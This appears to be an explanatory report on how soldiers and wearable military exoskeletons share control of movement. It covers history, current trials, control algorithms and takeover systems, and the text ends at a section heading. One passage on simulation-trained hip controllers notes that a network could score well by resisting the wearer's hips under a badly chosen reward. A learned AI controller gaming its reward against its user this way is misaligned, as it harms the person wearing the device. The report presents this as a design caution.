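# Shared control between soldiers and wearable military AI, and what happens to human agency when the machine overrides

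## What can machines worn by soldiers do today?

Armies have been trying for about sixty years to build machines that soldiers can wear. The oldest idea is a powered frame that multiplies the wearer's strength. Later designs add sensors that track heart rate and temperature, displays that show where the enemy may be, and software that adjusts the machine to the wearer's stride. Because the machine and the wearer act on the same body, designers have to decide which of them controls it when the machine does something the wearer doesn't intend.

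As of the end of 2026, the wearable machines that soldiers use or test make it easier to step, lift or bend, but the soldier chooses each movement. No publicly known wearable device takes over a soldier's body or overrides what the soldier intends. Other kinds of machines already do something close to this. Some fighter aircraft pull up automatically when the pilot does not, and some rifle sights hold back a shot. Much of what researchers know about takeovers comes from those machines, medical devices and laboratory experiments, so it should be applied cautiously to soldiers wearing powered suits.

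### Terms

An exoskeleton is a worn frame, usually with motors, that adds force to the wearer's joints or carries load. An exosuit is a soft version made of fabric and cables. *Emerging Technologies* (2018), a study for the US Army by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes rigid exoskeletons as load-bearing. By contrast, an exosuit pulls on the joints from outside, in parallel with the muscles, so the soldier's own bones still carry the whole rucksack, though moving it may take less effort. "Suit" alone means any combination of exoskeleton, sensors, display and medical devices that runs on software.

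In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same movement or decision at the same time. With power steering, for example, the driver turns the wheel and a motor adds force to the same turn. An override is a machine action that blocks, replaces or goes against what the wearer is doing or intends. A knee brace shares control when it adds force to a soldier's run, but it would override the soldier if it locked the knee to stop the run. Engineers also use "override" for the reverse case, called a pilot override or wearer override, in which the person cancels the machine's action.

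"Agency" is more ambiguous, because writers use it to mean at least three things. One is the sense of agency, the feeling that "I did this", which psychologists can measure and people can be mistaken about. Another is personal autonomy, a person's capacity and right to govern their own actions. A third is responsibility, meaning who should answer for what happened.

A soldier's feeling of control, his autonomy and his responsibility may not coincide in a single event. Suppose a suit locks a soldier's legs one step short of a hidden drop. He may wrongly feel that he stopped himself. If he agreed before the patrol that the suit could do this, the lock arguably respected his autonomy even though it interrupted what he was doing. If the sudden halt exposes a comrade to fire, who is responsible depends on orders, training and design, and very little on his feeling of having stopped himself. Machine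 autonomy is a separate concept, meaning the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without human input.

### A ladder of intervention

Wearable machines vary widely in how much they can intervene, and the table sorts them on that basis. Where there is no example from a suit, the table uses one from elsewhere.

| Rung | What the machine does | Example | Standing at the end of 2026 |
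|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows the wearer facts | Infantry tablet with suspected enemy positions | Fielded |
| Advise | Recommends an action | Rifle sight that marks where to aim | Fielded on rifles; headsets that suggest tactics are in development |
| Assist a chosen movement | Adds force to what the wearer is already doing | Hip exoskeleton that helps a step | Several armies are testing it; Germany plans a larger purchase |
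| Block an action | Holds back something the person has started | Rifle sight that delays a shot until the aim is good | Fielded on rifles; not publicly known in suits |
| Move the body | Drives the limbs with motors | Walking exoskeleton for paralysed people | Civilian medical use |
| Act while the wearer is unconscious | Acts with no human step | Suit that treats a wounded soldier | Imagined for suits; fielded in some fighter aircraft |

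The most basic wearable systems are becoming ordinary infantry equipment. *Bundeswehr bestellt Infanterie-Ausrüstung bei Rheinmetall*, a report by the Swiss financial site cash.ch, describes a German army order of equipment for 8,600 soldiers, to be delivered between November 2027 and December 2029. Each set includes protective vests and night-vision devices, and the order also covers tablets that show infantry soldiers suspected enemy positions. Software gives their superiors a live picture of where their own soldiers and the enemy are, but nothing in the order acts on the soldier's body.

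The clearest working example of a wearable machine that moves the body is civilian. New Atlas' *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet* describes Eve, a personal exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for sale. Twelve motors at the hips, knees and ankles move the legs of a wearer who cannot walk, while sensors continuously correct the balance. The wearer steers with a joystick. Eve has a fixed top speed of 0.25 metres per second, works only indoors on flat floors, and requires a trained caregiver to be present, so it is far from usable in combat. Sixteen patients tried it in the study behind the clearance. Researchers logged seventeen safety incidents, of which the device directly caused eight, mostly skin irritation and muscle spasms. If the power runs out, a brake lowers the wearer slowly to the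 ground.

The highest level of machine control, acting without asking the wearer, exists for soldiers only as a design aim. *Special Operations Command leads development of 'Iron Man' suit*, a U.S. Army article on the TALOS project, describes a possible suit that might start giving oxygen or controlling bleeding after its wearer was hit. CNAS mentions a related idea, a suit that would release wound-clotting foam if breached. Whether a suit should be allowed to treat its wearer without asking is a separate medical and ethical question.

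The ladder measures how much the machine does, so whether it acts with or against the wearer has to be judged separately at every rung. Eve is on a high rung because it supplies all the force in a paralysed person's step, but it does not override the person, who orders the step with the joystick. A rifle sight that delays a shot does far less, yet it can work against what the shooter wants at that instant.

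### Hardiman, HULC and TALOS

Hardiman, the first serious attempt at such a machine, was meant for lifting cargo. It began in 1965 as a joint project of the US Army and Navy, according to *Do You Even Lift, Bro?* (2016), GE's own history of the machine. In a report to its military sponsors, General Electric (1971) described a "mechanical garment" that would amplify the wearer's strength about 25 times, so that the maximum load of 1,500 pounds would feel like 60. The machine weighed 1,500 pounds and consisted of two frames, one inside the other, with the operator attached to the inner one.

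The concept put the machine "under intimate control of the operator", but General Electric's engineers could not make that control work. When they powered the shoulder joint in 1969, the arm lurched and the elbow would not work. Attempts to run the full exoskeleton produced violent, uncontrolled motion, and the team never switched it on with a person inside. Later work concentrated on one arm, which lifted the 750 pounds in its specification, but the company still had no safe way to join a person to the full machine.

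Lockheed Martin's HULC (Human Universal Load Carrier) was a battery-powered hydraulic frame for the legs and back that transferred the weight of a pack, up to about 200 pounds, to the ground. Lockheed licensed the design in 2009 from Berkeley Bionics, a Californian company. The US Army tested HULC but did not field it.

*Evaluation of U.S. Army Soldiers wearing a back exosuit* (Slaughter, Rodzak and colleagues, 2023) lists what had kept soldiers and the Army from accepting earlier devices: they were too heavy, bulky, rigid, expensive, unreliable or complicated, used too much power, or got in the way of other tasks. The last problem is easy to underrate. A frame that helps a soldier march may be a hindrance in a vehicle hatch or on a ladder, and a working day includes all of these.

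US Special Operations Command returned to the more ambitious design with TALOS, the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit, which it announced in 2013. Admiral William McRaven, then its commander, started the project after an operator died in a raid, to protect the first person through the door. The U.S. Army article lists the goals: full-body ballistic protection, superhuman strength, built-in computers and antennas, heating and cooling, and sensors for core temperature, skin temperature, heart rate, body position and hydration. The prototypes that CNAS described in 2018 were battery-powered hydraulic exoskeletons under a bulletproof shell.

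Power was the main obstacle. CNAS estimated that infantry on foot need 24 to 72 hours of it. Its best full-body comparison, a suit from the company Sarcos, could walk for eight hours on level ground with a 160-pound load, on 30 pounds of batteries. Walking continuously for 72 hours at that rate would take eight spare sets, which would weigh 240 pounds, 1.5 times the suit's load. Soldiers would use less power than this because they stop to rest, but rough ground and armour would increase the amount they need. CNAS also warned that a power failure could endanger the soldier inside the suit.

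The command had promised the armour by 2018, but a spokesman told the news site Task & Purpose that the prototype was "not currently suitable for operation in a close combat environment". Breaking Defense's *SOCOM’s Iron Man Must Die, So Iron Man Spinoffs Might Live* (2019) reported that some parts survived, among them audio that helps the wearer tell where a sound comes from and a battery pack built into body armour. The command's interest moved to what it called the Hyper-Enabled Operator, a concept concerned less with armour than with what the operator, who might now be a pilot in a lead aircraft, can see and know. That is a move down the ladder, from the upper rungs to informing.

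CNAS advised the Army to pursue a lower-body exoskeleton or exosuit first, with a formal purchasing programme in about five years, and to leave the full-body machine for ten years. It expected devices for single joints to cut a soldier's energy use by 5 to 10 percent in the near term. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, no nation appears close to an "Iron Man" soldier after nearly sixty years of military investment.

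### Devices on trial and on order in late 2026

Some military exoskeletons never reached service. "Often, that's because they overpromised and underperformed," said Anthony Ligouri, an engineer at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. He also blamed the lack of formal requirements that would have supported adoption. The current devices grew out of those failures. Each helps one part of the body with one kind of job, and several are civilian products.

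Ligouri was speaking to DVIDS, the US military's public-affairs news service, about a trial of Roam Robotics' Forge exoskeleton. Airmen of the 386th Air Expeditionary Wing wore it in January 2026 while they loaded aircraft and did maintenance. The Air Force chose air transportation specialists, who move cargo, after studying which jobs would benefit most. One specialist said that he felt "significantly better" at the end of the workday and that the device was not meant to give anyone super strength. The Air Force reports early productivity gains of "up to 40%", but it doesn't give the number of participants, a baseline or the method of measurement, so the figure is best read as a claim by an organisation deciding whether to buy the device.

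The best-documented military trial tested a much simpler device, the Soldier Assistive Bionic Exosuit for Resupply (SABER), which weighs 1.2 kilograms and has no motors or battery. Engineers at Vanderbilt University developed it with the 101st Airborne Division, whose artillery soldiers had named lifting as a major source of fatigue. The Army is also interested because back overuse injuries make up nearly a quarter of all its musculoskeletal injuries. Elastic bands run down the wearer's back to sleeves on the thighs. The soldier turns on the assistance by pulling a switch on the left shoulder, which locks a clutch. When the soldier then bends forward, the bands stretch and do part of the back muscles' work. Pinching the same switch releases the clutch so the soldier can run, sit or climb freely.

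Slaughter and colleagues tested the SABER suit on eleven volunteers during a live-fire exercise. The soldiers had been in the field for more than two weeks and were about ten hours into a fourteen-hour mission when they put the suits on. After 10 to 20 minutes of fitting and practice, they wore them for two to four hours. In that time, the howitzer crews lifted, loaded and fired more than 800 rounds weighing about 18 kilograms each. Nine of the ten soldiers who gave a view said the suit increased their ability to do their jobs, and all eleven said they would likely wear a finished version.

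The trial is good evidence that tired soldiers will tolerate the suit during real work, which is what the researchers set out to test. It provides little evidence about performance or injury. The result comes from a survey with no comparison group, and the people who ran the trial had designed the suit. Laboratory studies show that back devices of this type reduce muscle strain and spinal compression, but a few hours in the field could not show whether fewer soldiers get hurt over a year of use.

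According to Militarnyi's *German Army to Adopt Exoskeletons* (2026), the German procurement office has opened a tender for up to 2,000 commercial exoskeletons for the lower back and up to 500 for the shoulders, neck and arms. The tender does not specify which units will get them. Earlier German trials took place in logistics and engineering, with loads of up to 40 kilograms. In 2023, an engineering regiment tried prototypes while setting up a temporary fuel depot.

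Ukraine has taken powered devices closest to the fighting. In March 2026 the 7th Rapid Reaction Corps announced that its 147th Separate Artillery Brigade was testing leg exoskeletons at firing positions near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. According to corps figures reported in Euromaidan Press' *Gunners can carry a small car’s weight in shells every day*, the device weighs 2 kilograms, has ten operating modes, reduces the load on the leg muscles by up to 30 percent, and assists movement at up to 20 kilometres an hour and walking for up to 17.5 kilometres. A colonel in the corps said that gunners carry 15 to 30 shells a day, each weighing about 50 kilograms, and that in tests they tired less and worked faster. *First in Defense Forces*, from the national news agency Ukrinform, carries the same statement and adds that the armed forces are considering wider use. Neither outlet reports any measurements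 to support the colonel's summary.

The device appears to be a consumer product from the Chinese company Hypershell. BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Testing Exoskeletons* notes that the performance the corps announced matches what Hypershell advertises for its X Pro model, which sells for just under $1,000. The 30 percent figure is therefore probably the maker's specification rather than a measurement taken at the guns. It refers to the leg muscles, but BGR presents it as a 30 percent cut in the soldier's carrying load. That is a much larger claim, since a motor at the hip does not reduce the weight of a shell in a gunner's arms. The top speed and the range are also separate maximums, so a soldier should not expect to run at 20 kilometres an hour for 17 kilometres.

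Hypershell did not deny that the devices were its own, but told Popular Science that it does not sell its products for military use or condone such use (*Ukraine’s military brings exoskeletons to the front line*). It is unclear how the corps got the devices.

Other suppliers do want military customers. Edgerun, a startup, makes a hip-mounted exoskeleton that assists walking, "pushing you forward like an e-bike". Its chief executive says sales to Ukraine and the United States are close, though this is the company's own forecast (Ruitenberg, *Exoskeleton maker Edgerun close to sales to Ukraine and US, CEO says*, 4 December 2026). Ukraine is also trying the Gyurza-1, a purely mechanical frame with no battery to charge or electronics to jam. It is supposed to let a soldier carry up to 70 kilograms without excessive strain (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s new exoskeleton has no electronics, no power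 supply*, 2026).

The Ukrainian trial is the one that uses artificial intelligence, though in a small way. A press officer for the corps said that a phone app lets the soldier adjust the power or turn on an "AI mode", and that the basic buttons work without a phone. According to Popular Science, the app takes in the wearer's height, weight and sex, and algorithms adjust the device to the wearer's gait as they move. The software affects the timing and strength of the help but does not determine where the soldier goes or whether they stop.

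The wearer's control over SABER is cruder and easier to see, because the soldiers themselves decided when to pull and release the switch. None of the devices on trial or on order is publicly known to block, replace or override a movement its wearer has chosen, but they can still hinder movement. SABER's bands resist a forward bend while the clutch is locked, and a motor that pushes at the wrong point in a stride works against the leg it is meant to help.

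## How do a wearer and a powered suit share control of movement?

A powered suit helps only when its motors push in the right direction at the right moment. The suit repeats the same cycle many times a second: sensors measure the body and the machine, the software infers what the wearer is about to do and sets an amount of help, and the motors deliver that help as torque. Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (Nm). A one-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre arm produces about 10 Nm. The wearer's muscles react to the push, and their reaction changes what the sensors measure next.

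### One stride in a powered boot

The ExoBoot, made by the US company Dephy, has a motor on the shin that pulls a belt to turn the foot downwards, as the calf muscles do when a walker pushes off the ground. Peng, Acosta-Sojo and colleagues (2022) describe how they programmed it in *Actuation Timing Perception of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton*. Sensors in the boot measure the ankle's angle and speed of rotation, among other things, a thousand times a second. The software uses the rotation to detect when the heel lands, and it assumes that the new stride will last as long as the average of the previous three.

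In the standard setting, the motor starts to push 26 percent of the way through the stride. The torque builds over the next quarter of the stride, peaks at 0.225 Nm per kilogram of body weight (18 Nm for an 80-kilogram person), and fades over the following tenth. For the rest of the stride the motor only keeps the belt from going slack, so the ankle moves freely.

The software here infers intent in a very simple way, by predicting that the next stride will resemble the last three. This works on a treadmill, but a soldier who dropped behind a wall in mid-stride might get a push meant for a step he was no longer taking.

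Wearers notice small errors in timing. Fifteen people, nearly all new to the powered boots, compared pairs of settings. On average, they could reliably tell two settings apart when the timing of the push differed by 2.8 percent of a stride, or about 30 milliseconds for a 1.1-second stride. One person never got used to the boots, even after the researchers tried other speeds and timings. He preferred a different timing for each leg, which the equipment did not allow.

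### Reading intent from muscles, joints and contact

A powered suit can detect a movement before the limb moves by using electromyography (EMG), which records the muscles' electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In the simplest scheme, which Beiter, Srinivasan and Leonessa (2024) describe in *Shared autonomy and positive power control for powered exoskeletons*, the motor adds torque in proportion to the measured muscle effort. But Gambon, Schmiedeler and Wensing note in *Characterizing Intent Changes in Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking Through Onboard Sensors* that EMG readings change each time a patient puts the device on, and even within a session as the patient moves and sweats. A soldier sweating under body armour would probably get even less consistent readings.

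Joint angles are easier to measure but contain less information. *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit* compares the two approaches on an inflatable sleeve that helps bend the arm. The version based on joint angle calculates the torque needed to hold the forearm up against gravity:

τ = m·g·l·sin θ

In the formula, m is the mass of the forearm, hand and outer part of the sleeve, g is gravitational acceleration, l is the distance from the elbow to the centre of that mass, and θ is the elbow angle. If the wearer picks up a heavy box, m stays the same, so the sleeve still supports only the arm. The muscle-based version adapts because the biceps works harder and the electrodes detect it.

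Contact force is another source. Sensors in a handle, strap or sole measure how hard the wearer pushes against the machine and in which direction. They don't need to touch the skin, but they measure the push only through whatever lies between the body and the frame.

All these methods sometimes misread the wearer. The elbow-sleeve researchers recorded people's brain activity, muscle activity and arm movement to test whether a computer could detect when the sleeve did something unexpected. Unexpected actions produced a recognisable electrical response in the brain, which software identified with an average accuracy of 77 percent. Accuracy was 78 percent using arm movement and 69 percent using muscle activity. Ordinary motion sensors therefore did as well as a cap of electrodes on the scalp, which would be harder to wear under a helmet. But both were wrong about a quarter of the time, so a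 suit that used either to detect its own errors would still often misjudge the wearer.

### Two torques on one joint

Engineers often describe shared control with a blending rule:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

The motors receive a command, u, which is a weighted average of the person's command and the machine's. The machine's share of authority, a, ranges from 0 to 1. If the person commands 40 units of force, the machine commands zero, and a is 0.25, the motors deliver 30. At a = 1, the person's input has no effect. This rule suits a remotely operated robot or an aircraft with electronic controls, where a person's input reaches the motors only through a computer that can reduce it.

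A suit's software cannot reduce its wearer's muscles in this way, because they pull directly on the bones. Beck, Shepherd and colleagues (2023), in *Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance*, treat the total torque at an ankle as a plain sum:

total torque = torque from the body + torque from the exoskeleton

Without a factor of (1 − a), the machine can prevail over a resisting wearer only by pushing harder than the wearer can. The table gives a hypothetical example in which a soldier tries to swing a leg forwards while the suit pushes it backwards. It assumes the soldier's hip muscles can produce at most 100 Nm and ignores the leg's weight and momentum. Positive totals move the leg forwards.

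| What the soldier does | Weak hip assist, limit 25 Nm | Strong rigid suit, limit 150 Nm |
|---|---|---|
| Swings the leg normally, 40 Nm | 40 − 25 = +15 Nm | 40 − 150 = −110 Nm |
| Resists with full strength, 100 Nm | 100 − 25 = +75 Nm | 100 − 150 = −50 Nm |
| Resists when exhausted, 20 Nm | 20 − 25 = −5 Nm | 20 − 150 = −130 Nm |

The weak device can slow a fresh soldier's step but cannot reverse it, while the strong one moves the leg backwards whatever he does. The motor's torque limit therefore sets how far an override can go, and a designer who wants the wearer to have final control can fit a small motor. But as the bottom row shows, a push that a soldier can overcome when rested may be too much for him when he is exhausted or wounded. A small motor also does not limit the force of a joint lock, because a brake or clutch can hold a joint with far more force than the motor could produce.

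Wearers also change their own effort when the machine pushes, so the total torque does not simply rise by the amount the motor adds. In one condition of Beck and colleagues' experiment, a boot pushed with up to 30 Nm at about the time the wearer's ankle muscles were responding to a disturbance. The peak total torque rose by only 8 Nm because the wearer's contribution fell by 14 Nm.

### Springs, corridors and positive power

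Impedance control makes a motor behave like a spring and a shock absorber attached to a moving target. The software holds a desired path for the joint and calculates:

τ = K·(θ_target − θ) + B·(ω_target − ω)

The first term grows with the distance between the target angle and the actual angle θ, and the second with the difference in speed, ω. K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B is the damping. Suppose a knee is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off the path and moving at the target speed. With K at 50 Nm per radian, the wearer feels a nudge of 10 Nm. With K at 500, the motor pushes with 100 Nm, if it is strong enough. Raising K in the software can therefore turn guidance into something close to an override.

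Assist-as-needed control, which comes from rehabilitation, reduces the machine's help as the person does more. A common version corrects the leg only when it moves outside a corridor around the target path. This makes sense for a patient relearning to walk, because the therapist knows what a good step looks like. It is riskier for a soldier, who may leave the normal path on purpose to step over a wire.

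Gambon and colleagues measured how a path-correcting controller affects a user's ability to change speed. Two experienced users, one able-bodied and one with a partial spinal cord injury, walked in the EksoGT, a rigid rehabilitation suit, and sped up or slowed down on command. In "Free" mode the suit supported the legs without steering them. In "Adaptive" mode it waited for the user to shift weight, then corrected the swinging leg towards a preset path. When told to speed up, the able-bodied user cut his stride time from 1.38 to 0.97 seconds in Free mode, but only from 1.28 to 1.20 seconds in Adaptive mode, which was not a statistically significant change. Longer strides partly made up for this. His speed, calculated as stride length divided by stride time, rose by about 54 percent in Free mode and 14 percent in Adaptive mode. The injured user's gains were similar in both modes, at 16 percent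 in Free and 13 percent in Adaptive.

The wearer's suppressed intention to speed up was still detectable in the motor currents. The researchers compared the currents before and after the command to speed up, at a hundred points of the stride for each joint. For the able-bodied user, the currents differed significantly at 29 points in Free mode and 59 in Adaptive mode. For the injured user, they differed at 0 and 24. The currents changed because the motors had to work against the wearer. A suit could use this signal to give way when its wearer persists, without any sensors on the skin. The idea is promising but needs testing, since the study included only two people.

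Beiter and colleagues, at Virginia Tech and Clemson University, took a different approach and separated the person's goals from the machine's. Their exoskeleton is a pair of robot arms with ten motorised joints, mounted on a fixed stand. The user holds two handles with force sensors and has no other attachment to the arms. One controller turns the user's push into movement. The other follows a task that the engineers designed beforehand. At every instant the software looks for the joint accelerations that minimise a total cost:

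J = Σ ‖C·(desired acceleration − actual acceleration)‖² + a penalty for effort

The sum runs over the goals, each with its own weight C. When the user and the preset task call for different movements, the weights determine which goal the movement comes closer to meeting. The researchers add a measure called "acceptance", which estimates how well the machine's goal matches the user's. The machine can do a repetitive job without any effort from the user when the match is good, but control returns to the user when it is poor. The software also updates the machine's goal to fit what the user has been doing.

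The researchers call the user's part of this system positive power control. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by rotational speed, P = τ·ω. It is positive when the motor pushes the joint in the direction it is already turning and negative when the motor resists that rotation. The controller is meant to let the user command useful work by pushing, so that the machine helps with the task as well as with the motion.

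In this machine the person's push is a signal to a computer, so the weights can play the same role as a in the blending rule. This would not fully carry over to a suit strapped to a soldier's legs, because the muscles act on the joint whatever the weights are. The soldier also could not let go of the suit the way the laboratory user can let go of the handles.

A suit that can supply only positive power would be hard to use against its wearer, but it also could not protect the wearer. Stopping a leg one step short of a drop, for example, requires negative power, which means pushing against the leg's motion.

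### Controllers trained in simulation

Several groups now use machine learning to train the whole chain from sensor to torque. An influential design by Molinaro and colleagues uses a neural network to estimate the torque that the wearer's muscles are producing at a joint, and bases its assistance on that estimate. It does not need to classify the activity first as walking, climbing or standing up. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) calls this approach the state of the art, but it depends on large sets of measurements from people in laboratories. Newer controllers get much of their training on simulated bodies instead.

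*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes training two neural networks, one controlling 26 muscles of a virtual walker and the other a motor at each hip. Training both at once can fail because each network keeps changing the conditions under which the other learns, so the researchers trained them in stages. The virtual walker first learned to walk, then to walk with the weight of the device but no assistance from it. Next, the researchers froze the walker's network while the exoskeleton's network learned when to push, with at most 6 Nm of torque. Finally, both networks learned together, with up to 25 Nm at each hip.

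The scoring rule in the last stage rewards positive power and penalises large or jerky torques. In an earlier stage, the walker earned points for keeping its hips close to a recorded human stride. The researchers removed those points for the exoskeleton's training, because the exoskeleton could otherwise have scored well by resisting the hips and holding them to the recording. Leaving a similar reward in place when training a soldier's suit could produce a device that scores well while resisting the wearer's movements.

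Yuan and colleagues then put the trained network on a real hip exoskeleton, without adjusting it to individual wearers, and tested it on eight healthy adults who were not soldiers and carried no rucksacks. The network takes in the last three readings of hip angle and speed, and its own last three outputs, fifty times a second. Walking with the motors on used 19.7 percent less energy than walking with the device switched off. The saving was only 9.1 percent compared with wearing no device, because the exoskeleton weighs 5.94 kilograms and raised energy use by 13.1 percent when it gave no help. The smaller figure matters more to a soldier deciding whether to wear it. Nearly all the mechanical power was positive, including on ramps and stairs that were not part of the training.

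Yuan and colleagues' network converts motion directly into torque, with no separate stage that labels the wearer's intent. An engineer investigating a bad push would therefore find no recorded guess about what the wearer was trying to do. Molinaro's design gives engineers more to inspect, because its estimate of muscle torque can be compared with laboratory measurements. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the network's output is always a number between −1 and 1, which other software multiplies by a preset torque limit, so the motor cannot push harder than that limit even if the output is wrong.

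*Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) describes a method for training controllers for people with muscle weakness as well as healthy users. *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (2026) checks simulation-trained networks against recordings of real walking on level ground and ramps. In that study, small shifts in the torque delay noticeably changed how much positive power the torque would add. Timing therefore matters as much to a learned controller as to the ExoBoot's simple rule.

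### Acting before the wearer can

In the examples so far, a good controller follows the wearer. The best evidence for a machine that acts first comes from research on balance. Beck and colleagues put ten healthy young adults in ExoBoots on a platform that suddenly slid backwards, which tips a standing person forwards. The participants had to stay upright with their arms crossed and without taking a step. In each of 75 slides, the boots did almost nothing, pushed early or pushed late, in random order. Both the early and late pushes rose to 30 Nm in 50 milliseconds and faded over the next 150.

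The early push began about 68 milliseconds after the platform moved. The main calf muscle became active at about 101 milliseconds, and the ankle began to produce a correcting torque at about 130. The late push began at 171 milliseconds, at about the same time as the body's own response or just after it.

The early push worked better than the late one, although the researchers had expected the reverse because a late push would reinforce the body's reaction without disturbing it. With almost no help from the boots, people lost their balance half the time when the platform slid 23.3 centimetres. With the early push, they withstood slides 9 percent larger, a gain of about two centimetres. The late push made no significant difference (p = 0.128). The analysis covered nine people and left out one who had crouched in anticipation.

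This result limits the use of muscle signals to control a suit. The signals come before a voluntary movement, but after a slip they come too late, because the muscles activate only when nerve signals reach them. To protect balance, a suit has to work from the body's motion and push before the wearer begins to respond. Gregory Sawicki, one of the researchers, said in Georgia Tech's account of the study that following the body's own reaction is "definitely not going to be good enough, at least for standing balance".

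For roughly 60 milliseconds, the boot also pushed without any active response from the wearer. A soldier could easily overpower 30 Nm at the ankle, but not in that short a time. Torque limits therefore protect the wearer's control less well when the machine acts quickly.

The early push still served the participants' aim of staying upright, although it resisted the way their ankles were bending and so at first took power out of the movement. Their bodies did not seem to fight it. The calf muscle's first response fell by 18 percent, and the shin muscle that would have opposed the push was no more active than usual. These findings leave open whether wearers would feel that they had recovered their balance themselves, and whether a two-centimetre gain would justify permitting a machine to act first.

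More force did not reliably help. *More isn't always better* (Kim, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) analysed other trials from the same larger study, with smaller slides and early pushes of 15 or 30 Nm. The 15 Nm push reduced how far all ten participants swayed, by 7 percent on average. Doubling the torque reduced sway further in five participants, made no difference in three and increased it in two. People who did better on a narrow balance beam tended to gain less from the stronger push, although with ten participants this could be chance (p = 0.06). If the pattern is real, fit young soldiers may gain less from a stronger push, because they are likely to have good balance already.

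Earlier results were mixed. Emmens, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2018), in *Effects of a powered ankle-foot orthosis on perturbed standing balance*, pushed ten healthy people wearing a powered ankle device and found that the choice of controller made no significant difference to how their bodies moved. Beck and colleagues also cite work in which fast torque helped people recover by stepping, and a walking study in which torque at the body's own speed did not help.

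Beck and colleagues' boots pushed whenever they accelerated backwards by more than a set amount with little sideways movement. This worked because the participants were standing still on the platform. On patrol, a marching soldier's boots accelerate constantly, and a false alarm would suddenly shove someone who was stable.

### What sharing control costs in attention

The best evidence on attention comes from a study of twelve military personnel, *Physical and Cognitive Load Effects Due to a Powered Lower-Body Exoskeleton* (Bequette, Norton and colleagues, 2020). Each participant followed a leader round an obstacle course wearing a powered knee exoskeleton, wearing the same device switched off, and without it. They carried packs of up to 80 pounds, according to MIT News' *Movement-enhancing exoskeletons may impair decision making*. They also had to press a button on a mock rifle when a light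 came on, answer radio calls and add up reports of enemy numbers.

Five of the twelve participants reacted significantly more slowly to the lights in the powered exoskeleton than without it. MIT News, covering an earlier conference presentation, reported seven. As a group, participants rated the workload higher with the exoskeleton, whether it was on or off. Their distance from the leader was steadiest without it and least steady with it switched off, which suggests that the motors offset some of the difficulty caused by the frame.

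The differences between individuals are as important as the overall mental burden. Some participants did just as well in the exoskeleton as without it, and the researchers could not tell why. Bequette's thesis behind the study, *The effect of a lower-Body exoskeleton on physical and cognitive warfighter performance*, concludes that the powered device appeared to impose a mental burden but that the mechanism is unknown. It is also unknown how much delay would matter in combat. An army could test soldiers individually before issuing suits, as it does for other demanding equipment.

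A more rigid machine had a clearer effect on civilians. In *An outdoor dual-task study on cognitive-motor interference during exoskeleton-assisted walking* (2025), Riedel, Marinou and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany had twenty healthy students count down in sevens from a three-digit number while walking with and without TWIN, an exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries that moves the legs along preset paths. In the exoskeleton, correct answers fell by 14 percent, from about 21 a minute to 18, mainly because the students answered more slowly, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

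The effect was large by the usual standard. Partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with the experimental condition after stable differences between people are removed, was 0.38 across sitting, normal walking and walking in the exoskeleton. For ratings of mental workload, it was 0.70 between the two kinds of walking. While doing the arithmetic, the students rated their mental workload at 60 out of 100 in the exoskeleton and 41 without it.

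TWIN is an extreme case. The students needed crutches and moved at 0.10 metres per second, compared with 1.31 when walking normally, so the figures should not be applied to a light hip assist. Unexpectedly, the students walked slightly faster in the exoskeleton while doing the arithmetic. The researchers suggest that distracted people resisted the machine less. If that is right, a soldier absorbed in a radio message may go along with a movement he would otherwise resist.

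Practice helped within a single session of about twenty minutes. Correct answers in the exoskeleton rose from about 16 to 18 a minute between the first and third attempts, with no significant gain after the second. In *Cognitive-Motor Interference in Human-Exoskeleton Interaction*, Riedel (2026) adds a treadmill experiment in which people wore leg weights but no motors. He concludes that poorly fitting equipment draws attention to walking, and that brief practice reduces this demand on attention without removing it. Neither he nor the MIT-led team followed people through weeks of use, which a soldier's training would involve.

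The US Army has looked for physical signs of this adaptation. Its article *Army study looks at how exoskeleton tech adapts to Soldiers* (2021) describes an experiment in which twenty people, a few of them soldiers, walked on a treadmill for about an hour with and without help from ExoBoots. Researchers recorded brain activity through 128 electrodes, along with muscle signals and movement. They wanted to find the signals that best track how a person is coping and eventually build them into the exoskeleton's controls, but the article gives no results. Attaching the sensors took two hours, so a version for patrols would have to use far fewer.

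## When should a protective system take over from a person?

Beck and colleagues' boots pushed before their wearers could respond, but only for a fifth of a second. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on some fighter aircraft takes over much more fully. When a pilot is about to hit the ground, it takes the controls, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it on the F-16 since 2014 and on the F-35 since 2019.

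Auto-GCAS is the best-documented machine that overrides a combatant. Its record strongly supports takeover when a crash is almost certain, the pilot has no time left to prevent it, and a mistaken takeover would interrupt the pilot's flying for only a few seconds. These conditions would seldom hold for a suit worn by an infantry soldier, because dangers on foot are harder to recognise and an unwanted movement could kill.

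### Why warnings fell short

The system is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", when a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented in cloud, absorbed in a target, or unconscious after a tight turn has drained blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

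Engineers first added numerous warning systems to fighters and attack aircraft, but a US defence study in 2005–06 found that these aircraft were still hitting the ground at the same rate (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*). Some pilots switched the warnings off because too many were false. Others could misread a warning or fly the escape manoeuvre badly. Warnings also can't help a pilot who has blacked out. These blackouts last 12 seconds on average, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

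### How Auto-GCAS recovers an aircraft

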